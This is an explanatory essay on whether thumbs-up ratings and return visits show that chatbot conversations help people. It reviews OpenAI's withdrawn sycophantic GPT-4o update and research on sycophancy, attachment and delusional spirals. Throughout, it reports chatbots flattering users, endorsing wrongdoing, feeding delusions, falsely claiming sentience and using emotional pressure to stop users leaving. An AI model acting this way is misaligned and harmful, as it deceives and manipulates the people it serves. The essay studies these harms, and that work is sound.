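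The thumbs-rating reward used to train HH, the version OpenAI withdrew, can't explain most of the more serious harms that people associate with the episode. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Altman began receiving puzzling emails from users who thought ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had in March, before HH existed. The worst reports involve people who came back daily for hours over the spring and summer, but HH was in general use for less than a week.

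The cases also have no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how many of these people would have become ill anyway. Some doctors think sycophantic chatbots can trigger or worsen such crises. According to Low's copy of the Journal report, OpenAI and others consider it unsettled how large a role AI plays.

### Seventy people in a hundred thousand

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It estimated that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people.

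Suppose OpenAI tests a new version on 100,000 people, an invented number. At 0.07%, 70 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Imagine that everyone rates the chatbot from 1 to 5, and that the new version is so bad for these 70 that all of their ratings fall from 5 to 1. The average rating would fall by

$$\frac{70 \times 4}{100{,}000} = 0.0028 \text{ points.}$$

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1, chance alone typically makes two groups of this size differ by about 0.0045 points. The 70 people's misery would change the average too little to distinguish from chance. If everyone else rated the new version 0.01 points higher, the average would still go up.

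The 70 might not give low ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Someone who believes this may well click thumbs-up and come back the next morning, which would improve the company's figures for both ratings and return visits.

Counting people with signs of distress would work better than averaging ratings. If the number rose from 70 in the old version's group to 100 in the new version's, the difference of 30 would be more than twice what chance typically produces (about 13), and a company that looked for it would probably notice. But OpenAI warns that finding most of the real cases means accepting some false alarms. If 35 of the original 70 were false alarms and the number of real cases rose from 35 to 50, the total would rise only to 85, which could easily be chance. In April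 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it would have missed even the larger rise.

OpenAI's estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused any of these states, because psychosis and mania occur in every population and OpenAI gives no comparison with similar people who don't use ChatGPT. OpenAI also did the analysis after it released GPT-5, so the results can't show whether HH or GG made anything worse. The company expects its figures may change materially as its methods improve. Mental health professionals who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries thought OpenAI might be understating the risk, because some studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. But many more people are prone to delusions than are in a crisis, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

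### How much the episode proves

OpenAI concluded that launching HH because users liked it "was the wrong call". This is unusually direct evidence, coming from a company with access to its own data. The case also weakens the argument that return visits can correct errors in ratings, since test users both preferred HH and came back to it more.

But HH combined several changes, so both results are hard to interpret. The thumbs reward may not have been the main cause of the sycophancy, and people may have returned because of HH's fresher data or changes to memory rather than its sycophancy.

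It is also unclear whether most users disliked HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the "most vocal users" hated it, and OpenAI's posts include no ratings from after the release. A defender of users' choices could reasonably object that the company took a popular chatbot away from a satisfied majority because a minority complained loudly. The complaints were also user feedback, and they exposed the problem within days.

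Unlike the test users, the people who complained probably knew that ChatGPT praised bad ideas too. Someone whose business plan it praises can't tell from that conversation whether it would praise any plan. Once people tried it on a business idea involving soggy cereal and compared replies in public, they could see that its praise didn't mean an idea was good. This explanation fits the events, but nobody has tested it.

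The episode is also stronger evidence against relying on early return visits than against relying on retention over many months. People who enjoy flattery in the first week may tire of it by the tenth, and a longer test might have shown them leaving. The episode shows that approval can favour a chatbot with an obvious fault, but not how much that fault hurt people, because OpenAI did not measure whether HH's users were better or worse off.

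### User feedback since the rollback

OpenAI kept training on user feedback. For GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, it also scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal to reduce it, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

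The results from real conversations are more convincing, because a model trained on a score can learn to do well on similar tests. Those results still depend on how OpenAI defines sycophancy. The router, which decides which GPT-5 model answers a message, continued to learn from users' preferences and from when they switched models.

That same month OpenAI merged the Model Behavior team, which had about 14 researchers, into the larger Post Training team, according to TechBriefly (2025). The merger may have brought people who notice sycophancy closer to training, or made it harder for them to object. After users complained that GPT-5 was cold, OpenAI made it friendlier with touches such as "Good question". OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to an announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its developer forum. The person who quoted it was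 already annoyed to see "Great question!" in replies where it hadn't appeared before.

Growth had become a more urgent concern by October, when Turley's staff received the goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Platformer reports that ChatGPT's usage had been flat since the summer, while Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. Daily use was one of the measures on which HH had done well, though OpenAI could also have pursued the 5% goal without flattery, through faster replies or new features.

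In December Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that he thought the company had mitigated the worst effects of training on such signals. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. A spokeswoman said the company balanced feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, but she did not say how much weight feedback now had.

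Outsiders may eventually find out through a state investigation or lawsuits. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded records from OpenAI on subjects including sycophancy, engagement and retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). OpenAI said it would engage constructively with them. A California court had already grouped lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into a single proceeding, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

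In the same update, OpenAI described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives results from such tests for ChatGPT's new default models. A simulated user responds to what the chatbot writes and tries to draw out bad replies, so the tests can catch problems that emerge only after many messages. One of the new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, did significantly worse than its predecessor in conversations about self-harm. But when OpenAI tried the model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

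As in April 2025, OpenAI went ahead with a warning from one kind of test and a reassuring result from real users. This time the reassuring result was a count of bad replies, which is much better evidence of safety than a count of thumbs-ups. The count could still miss a rise in bad replies that affects only a few dozen people. The safety section has no separate score for sycophancy.

OpenAI also tested the August models on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, and both models made fewer errors than their predecessor. OpenAI used the users' complaints only to choose the questions. A grading model with web access checked the answers, so the chatbot couldn't improve its score by being agreeable.

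## Do high ratings mark the conversations that help?

OpenAI knew that test users liked the flattering GPT-4o update, but it did not measure how those users fared. To test whether high ratings identify the conversations that help people, researchers need a second measure that doesn't depend on whether the user was pleased. They might check whether the user came away with a false belief, reconciled with someone after a quarrel, or enjoyed time with friends three weeks later. This research goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 15,000 pairs of chatbot replies and found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views.

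### False beliefs and regretted messages

Ratings can protect users only if they fall when a chatbot does harm. *Who's in Charge?* checked for this in more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Another copy of Claude graded each conversation for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, let Claude decide what was right and wrong, or hand over personal decisions, for example by sending messages exactly as Claude wrote them.

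For each risk, thumbs-ups made up a larger share of the ratings for conversations graded moderate or severe than for rated conversations as a whole. The pattern held across subject areas, so it did not arise merely because people rate chats about relationships more generously than chats about code.

Risky conversations do not always cause harm, since someone who asks Claude what to do may get good advice. The few conversations in which something had visibly gone wrong are more revealing. The share of thumbs-ups was again above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but far below average when they had acted on Claude's words or its moral verdicts against their own values.

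The same researchers describe such cases in their separate sample of 1.5 million conversations. Some users came to believe elaborate conspiracies and said things like "you've opened my eyes". They acted on these beliefs by cancelling subscriptions or ending relationships, and most showed no regret. Others sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and soon returned to say it hadn't sounded like them.

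Ratings can therefore reflect only the harm that users notice. The false beliefs were most often about what other people think and feel. If the chatbot falsely tells Martin that his two friends never really cared about him, he may find this perceptive and click thumbs-up. If he sends them a cold message it drafted and gets a furious reply, he may click thumbs-down. Training the chatbot on these clicks would discourage the cold message but encourage the false claim, which could hurt him just as much.

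But the contrast is partly a product of the method. The grading model often identified harmful actions by the user's regret, and people who regret following advice tend to rate it badly. It identified many false beliefs by the user's enthusiasm, which tends to go with a thumbs-up. The result is good evidence that thumbs-ups don't screen out false beliefs, but weaker evidence that false beliefs make a thumbs-up more likely.

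The researchers acknowledge several limitations. A rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have been thanking Claude for a different part of it. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a better reply. People who leave ratings differ from other users, and the grading model makes mistakes. Some users may also want to defer to a chatbot, which is their right.

The researchers also checked whether the bias carries over into training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead a chatbot to take over a user's judgment, had Claude generate 32 replies to each, and selected the replies scored highest by a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection did not much change the share of bad replies. A reward model trained for more than pleasing the user can apparently avoid the bias in raw clicks, but this one did little to correct the problem.

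### Advice about quarrels

Unlike conversation logs, an experiment can show what a different reply would have done. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these writers was in the wrong, yet eleven leading chatbots endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

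They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. With some participants, the chatbot took their side about as often as commercial chatbots do, and with the rest it disapproved. The table shows the effect of the endorsing replies, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

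| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

A company choosing between the two styles by ratings or by intended return visits would have picked the flattering one. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

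Participants often called the flattering chatbots "objective" or "fair". One reason, according to Stanford University (2026), is that these chatbots rarely told users outright that they were right and instead used neutral, academic language. When a user admitted deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, the reply began, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire". Users who take such a reply for an impartial opinion are unlikely to rate it lower for flattery.

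It is less clear whether anyone was worse off. Being less willing to apologize is a harm only if an apology is due. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's readers had at least judged that the writer was at fault. Nobody judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, and the flattering chatbot may have talked some people out of apologies they didn't owe. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after the conversation, not whether friendships recovered or how anyone felt a month later.

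The experiments had no neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers tended to take them as approval. The flattering replies may therefore have earned higher ratings both because people like praise and because they dislike criticism. The difference in willingness to apologize may also come more from criticism increasing it than from flattery reducing it.

### Three weeks of agreement

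A longer trial, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral chatbot. It followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some had no chatbot, and the others had twelve conversations with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. The researchers made the neutral version by running its replies through the model again to remove any validating language. Participants chose from 16 topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, which the researchers had picked because easy agreement could do damage.

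| Measure | Sycophantic chatbot compared with neutral chatbot |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | Higher |
| Rated helpfulness of the conversations | Higher |
| Feeling better after a conversation | More so |
| Intention to follow the advice | Stronger |
| Satisfaction with real social contact | Lower (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7) |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference |
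| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference |
| Openness to being wrong | No clear difference |
| Emotional wellbeing | No clear difference |

The sycophantic chatbot clearly got more approval than the neutral one, but its users did no better on any measure of life outside the chat, and they scored lower on one, social satisfaction. That difference was small, at 0.19 points or about a fifth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen user of the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic one about 56% of the time.

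That result calls for some caution. The researchers planned to measure social satisfaction but classed it as exploratory, and three of their four main outcomes showed no clear effect. The fourth was how inclined people were to take personal problems to the chatbot rather than to friends and family. The sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap between the two by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale. That change is closer to a measure of approval than of harm, unless the chatbot gives worse advice or people miss their friends.

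Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot made friends seem less understanding by comparison. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, but in the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13 points. Martin's friends may need half an hour to understand what he means about his job. After three weeks with a chatbot that seems to understand at once, he may start to find their questions annoying. The statistics fit this explanation but can't establish it, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to feel more or less understood.

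The researchers tested another explanation, that flattery lowers people's opinion of whoever they are in conflict with. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more than a conversation with the neutral one did. This suggests that some of the gap Cheng and colleagues found came from the criticism their other chatbot offered. The two experiments tested different questions, so their results don't contradict each other.

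Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 participants talk briefly with each of the three versions, unlabeled and in random order, and pick the one they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic version got 54.6% of the votes, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, and they were more likely than those who picked the challenging version to say that their choice was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Asking which version was most useful might therefore have produced a closer result, but a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies doesn't record why the person made it.

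### Fifty-two Replika users

These experiments compare chatbots, but a company might also want to know whether its most satisfied users are the ones doing well. *Confiding in AI* (2026), a senior thesis at Princeton University, examined this using data from a three-week trial of the companion app Replika, with 52 users and 36,027 turns of conversation. It found no correlation between how much users liked the chatbot and how their wellbeing changed.

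That is a striking result for a companion app, but 52 people are too few to show that the two are unrelated. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. If a sample of $n$ people shows a correlation of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is roughly

$$\pm\tanh\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

With $n = 52$, this gives a range of −0.27 to 0.27. If a company guessed which of two random users was doing better by picking the one who liked the chatbot more, it would be right about 59% of the time at the top of that range and 41% at the bottom. The study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value was about 0.38 or more. To have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, it would have needed nearly 800 people. The large number of turns doesn't solve this, because it describes each user's behaviour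 more precisely without adding any users.

The thesis concludes that satisfaction is not a reliable proxy for wellbeing. Its data rule out the kind of close relationship a company would want before relying on satisfaction alone, such as a correlation of 0.6. They don't rule out a modest positive or negative relationship.

The thesis also sorted what users and chatbots wrote into 44 types of behaviour. Users who criticized themselves, voiced distress or went over the same worries tended to like the chatbot more. A largely different set of signs of distress correlated with loneliness and with declines in self-esteem and social health. With 44 types, about two would pass the usual test of significance for any one outcome by chance, so the individual links need confirmation. If the link between distress and liking is real, a simple explanation is that a kind reply means more to someone who is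 miserable, whether or not it changes anything for them.

High satisfaction doesn't always mean success in ordinary tasks either. In *Mind the Style* (2026), frequent chatbot users were more satisfied with the experiment's chatbot but less likely to succeed at the task they used it for. The study did not assign people to be frequent users, so it can't show why. Perhaps some use chatbots often because they find such tasks hard. Whatever the reason, frequent ChatGPT users also seem somewhat more likely to leave ratings, so a company could learn mostly from satisfied people who did worse than average.

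The same experiment found that a friendly style raised satisfaction, even after the researchers accounted for whether people had succeeded. Satisfaction scores therefore partly measure friendliness, which is fine if companies allow for it when comparing a warm chatbot with a brusque one.

### Where ratings follow quality

The best reply to all this is that the harms are small and that, for much of what people do with chatbots, they do approve more of the better answer. The strongest evidence for this is in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, in which Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as working out a tax bill, investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then chose, either alone or after a chat of up to four minutes. Some chatted with an ordinary chatbot, and others with one instructed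 to make them feel confident in their leaning.

Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot. The more sycophantic chatbot also stated fewer facts and gave the right answer less often. Users rated it slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment on 5-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, though that difference could be due to chance. They more clearly preferred the newer of the two models behind the chatbots, GPT-5.2, rating it 0.18 points more useful than GPT-4o.

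The ordinary chatbot also seems to have done some good. When a decision had a correct answer, people who had talked to it made errors about an eighth of a standard deviation smaller than those of people who decided alone. It also brought people with opposite leanings about a fifth of a standard deviation closer together, while the more sycophantic chatbot had almost no effect on the gap between them. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann asked for predictions, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push such people further apart.

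Moving closer together isn't always an improvement, since two people who differ over how much to give a stranger may both be following their own values. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that flattery may be more harmful where a person's identity is at stake, as in politics or personal conflict. Their participants were solving short problems, such as estimating somebody else's taxes, often with money depending on the answer. Few people would have much pride invested in that estimate, but Martin has a great deal invested in whether he has been a bad friend.

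The result also seems to conflict with the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot. But their neutral chatbot used no validating language, while the ordinary one here already agreed with users most of the time. People may like a moderate amount of agreement but not want more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies have already found roughly the level users prefer. They tested 102 other models on the same decisions and found no trend towards more sycophancy since 2024. This is evidence against the fear that ratings must make chatbots ever more flattering, but it doesn't show that the level users like is good for them.

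The kind of flattery also affects how people judge a chatbot. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a chatbot and somebody else and judge the chatbot. Readers thought well of chatbots that seemed excited to engage, and badly of those that grovelled or flattered excessively. Their reactions to uncritical agreement were mixed. Flattery is probably easier to spot when it is aimed at another person, so users may be more forgiving than these readers were. Still, if users mark down grovelling but tolerate agreement, training on their ratings could produce a chatbot that never gushes and calmly takes the user's side, much like the reply about the two years of pretended unemployment.

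People also value the truth. When Sharma and colleagues compared replies that corrected a user's mistake with well-written replies that agreed with it, people tended to prefer the correction, though not reliably.

Ratings can be a decent guide overall and still fail to flag the conversations that mislead people. Suppose users rate 10,000 conversations. Of these, 6,000 help and get a thumbs-up 90% of the time, 3,900 don't help and get one 50% of the time, and 100 leave the user with a false belief and get one 85% of the time. Then 73% of the conversations with a thumbs-up helped, compared with 23% of those with a thumbs-down. But the misleading conversations get a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation does, 85% of the time compared with 74%.

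In *Who's in Charge?*, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, but less than 1% of those about software did. A company could reasonably trust its ratings for code but not for marriage advice, much as Anderson and colleagues propose.

### How much a small effect matters

A defender of ratings can fairly point out that these studies found only small effects. Three weeks with a chatbot built to agree, on topics chosen to make agreement risky, lowered satisfaction with other people by less than a fifth of a point and did not change emotional wellbeing. If conversations people enjoy have only that effect, many people would accept it.

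But a small preference among users can have a large effect on a chatbot. If people prefer the flattering reply in 55 of 100 comparisons, a chatbot trained to win comparisons learns to flatter nearly every time, rather than 55% of the time, because flattery is more likely to win each one. Other parts of its training may prevent this, but otherwise the direction of the preference matters more than its size. People preferred flattery when they discussed their own conflicts and dilemmas, but slightly preferred replies without extra flattery when they worked on problems about money and judgment.

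The averages could also hide serious harm to a few people. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for this and found no sign that people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI were affected more. That is reassuring about broad groups, but the trial was too small to show whether rare groups were harmed. At OpenAI's estimated weekly rate of possible psychosis or mania, a sample of 1,364 people would include about one case.

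## Do people come back because they are helped?

People sometimes return to a chatbot that doesn't help them. Someone might open it again because the last visit helped, because the problem is still there, or out of habit. They might be attached to it, the product might have pressed them to return, or they might have nobody else to ask. A return visit may still be better evidence of help than a thumbs-up, because the user has had time to find out whether the last conversation was any good.

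### Reasons to open the app again

Owen, who is practising the difficult call to his brother, comes back because yesterday's practice made today's easier. People who defend return visits as a sign of help have this kind of case in mind, and it is probably common.

Other people come back because they still feel bad. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that almost half of the severely distressed adults who use generative AI turn to it for help. They have a reason to return for as long as the distress lasts, so they might keep using a chatbot for months even if it did nothing for them.

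A habit is behaviour that a familiar situation triggers after enough repetition. Martin may have started his nightly chats because he was lonely, but he may now continue them because he is in bed and it is eleven o'clock.

Attachment is a stronger tie. In psychology it usually means a bond with someone who offers comfort in distress and the confidence to explore. *Human-AI attachment* explains that people seek that person out when they are upset and suffer when they are apart. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), some users of AI companions grieve when the company changes the companion's personality. A person who feels this way may keep visiting through weeks of disappointing conversations.

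The product can also pressure users to stay or come back. Neuroscience News reports that Character.AI warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love we shared". Chai's chatbots may message users who have gone offline.

Finally, people may come back because they have nowhere else to go. *Tool or Companion?* cites the cost and scarcity of psychological care, and the appeal of something that is always available. If someone on a waiting list for therapy talks to a chatbot at three in the morning, the long wait explains the visit as much as the chatbot's quality does.

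### Two users with the same record

Two more invented users, Lena and Paul, each open a chatbot on 20 days in June. Lena looks after her mother, who has dementia. She uses the chatbot to plan the next day, which helps her sleep better, and joins a carers' group it suggested. Paul is afraid that something is wrong with his heart. Each time, he asks whether a twinge in his chest is dangerous, and the chatbot tells him it probably isn't. He feels better until the next twinge, but by the end of the month he has given up football.

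Any retention formula gives both of them the same score. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* makes the same point about frequency of use, noting that people who use conversational AI about equally often may be enjoying it casually, getting a little extra reassurance, or relying on it as a central way to manage their emotions.

A chatbot could do more for Paul by helping him leave the question unanswered until the fear passes, but then he would have less reason to open it. Suppose a company tests two versions on 1,000 people each, all with worries like his. The reassuring version frees 200 of them from the worry within a month, and the more demanding version frees 600. In both groups, 20% of the people who have recovered are still using the chatbot at the end of the month, compared with 70% of those who are still worried. If $h$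 is the share who recover, $r_h$ their retention and $r_n$ the retention of everyone else, overall retention is

$$R = h\,r_h + (1-h)\,r_n = r_n - h\,(r_n - r_h)$$

The return rate is 60% for the reassuring version and 40% for the version that helped three times as many people. Each extra recovery lowers the rate when people who recover are less likely to return than people who don't.

The problem is worst for products with a single purpose. Someone who gets over a worry with ChatGPT's help may still come back for recipes, perhaps more readily because the earlier advice was good. Retention for a general assistant could therefore rise as it helps people more, but the company would need to know who had recovered to be sure.

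### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish liking something, which is taking pleasure in it, from wanting it, which is feeling a pull towards having it again. The two usually go together. But in 1989 the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, seemed to like sugar without wanting it. The rats no longer ate by themselves, but they still licked their lips when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths.

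People can also want something without enjoying it much. Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed in 1993 that repeated use of an addictive drug makes people want it more even if the pleasure doesn't grow, which would explain why they go on seeking a drug they no longer much enjoy. A milder example is picking up a phone for the tenth time in an hour and finding nothing interesting on it.

A thumbs-up is closer to a sign that a user liked a conversation, while a return visit is closer to a sign that they wanted another one. If chatbot users can keep wanting conversations that they like less, they could return as often as before, or more often, while getting less and less out of them.

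### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for such a split in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Kirk had also led the paper on socioaffective alignment.

The researchers used Llama 3.1, which Meta also used to build its character chatbot, and changed its manner with a steering vector. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it writes, to strengthen or weaken a trait. They made five versions by adding or subtracting different amounts of the vector. The coldest was formal and distant. The warmest joked, confided in the user, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own. The researchers call this behaviour relationship-seeking.

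In the main trial, 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, were asked to talk to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to a version, to discussing either personal matters or British policy debates, and to a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. About 89% finished. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

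The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. Apart from the two health measures, the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 11 points higher in the first session | Lead fell to 4 points by the twentieth |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference | Little change in the comparison |
| Feeling understood by it | 10 points higher | Fell for everyone, faster with warm versions |
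| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher | Rose for everyone, faster with warm versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 6 points higher | Measured at the start and end |
| Emotional health | No clear difference | Measured at the start and end |
| Social health | No clear difference | Measured at the start and end |

The warm versions' lead in engagement shrank because people tired of them and grew to like the cold ones. A company that compared the versions in a single session would have greatly overestimated the long-run appeal of warmth. This supports the suspicion that people may tire of a style that pleases them in an early test.

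Kirk and colleagues measured attachment mainly by how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended, and this sadness grew while enjoyment of the warm versions faded. They accept that novelty also wears off in a good friendship as the bond deepens. But friends usually come to understand each other better, whereas these participants felt less understood as the weeks went by.

None of this detectably improved people's emotional or social health. The emotional measure combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and the social measure combined loneliness and social connection. People felt a little more cheerful right after talking to a warm version than to a cold one, by 2.5 points on average, but that benefit also shrank.

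Kirk and colleagues then grouped participants by whether their wanting and liking had gone up or down, using sadness at the end of conversations as a proxy for wanting. Both rose in 45.2% of people and both fell in 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the chatbot more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency.

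That last figure is smaller than chance alone would produce. In total, 68.2% wanted the chatbot more and 41.1% liked it less. If the two changes were unrelated, about 28% of people would have shown both (0.682 × 0.411). The real figure is lower because wanting and liking mostly moved together, as a defender of return visits would expect.

The comparison between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person ended up wanting the chatbot more and liking it less. When the warm version was combined with personal conversations, the figure was one for every 11.

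Sadness is a rough measure of wanting, however. It rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad that something is over without feeling driven to go back. Participants also talked to the chatbot on a set schedule, so the trial can't show how often they would have returned by choice. The closest they came to a free choice was at the end, when they could spend extra time saying goodbye. About 44% did, with no clear overall difference between the warm and cold versions.

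Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at the same moderately warm setting, and the most effusive version put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less warm than that, but models had been getting warmer since 2023. A company that adjusted its chatbot's warmth to please users would tend to arrive at the setting at which users became most attached, and it would get no warning from its ratings.

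### What happens at goodbye

Some people who stay in a conversation have already tried to leave it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye to chatbots in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of logs, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

They then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply to each goodbye used emotional pressure to keep the user there. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies did. The rate was 13.5% on Chai, 26.5% on Character.AI, 31% on Replika, 57% on Talkie and 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies used emotional pressure.

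No real user was leaving in this test, although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells". On three of the apps, the researchers also picked popular characters at random, and some fans may enjoy a possessive character. The test also doesn't show whether a company wanted these replies or its training produced them by accident. Chai's early training ought to have discouraged easy goodbyes, yet Chai had the lowest share of these replies among the five apps.

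To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five messages modelled on those the apps send. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending in one of these messages and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

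| Reply to the farewell | Average time after it | Messages after it | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
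| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five replies kept people in the chat longer. De Freitas and colleagues describe the effect as an increase of up to 14 times, which roughly matches the rise in the number of messages. Time spent rose about sixfold at most, to only a minute and a half.

Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, those who read that the chatbot had one more thing to say were more curious than those who got a plain goodbye (68 against 51 out of 100), but both groups expected about the same enjoyment from carrying on (57). Nor did guilt explain the effect of the guilt-inducing replies, which made people angry and led some to write back in protest.

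Others were being polite. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to one of the manipulative messages, and in 75% of them the person said again that they were leaving. One participant reassured a pleading chatbot and then told it, "You take care of yourself too". A company would record these messages as engagement.

The experiment measured how long people stayed in the minutes after saying goodbye, not whether they returned the next day, and its participants had only just started using the chatbot. Still, the last column of the table suggests that some of these tactics would reduce retention. People who found the companion needy or threatening were more inclined to quit, which a test lasting several weeks might detect. Promising one more thing kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit, so neither session length nor retention would give a company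 a reason to remove that tactic.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers much longer conversations. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user becomes more and more convinced of something false, often with the chatbot's encouragement. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them, according to the users or their families. They found many of these people through a support group. Some users believed they had discovered new physics, and others believed their chatbot had become conscious. One died by suicide while messaging their chatbot.

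Moore and colleagues used a language model to label each message for features such as declarations of love. They then compared how long conversations continued after messages with and without each feature, adjusting for how far into the conversation each message came. On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot falsely claimed to be sentient.

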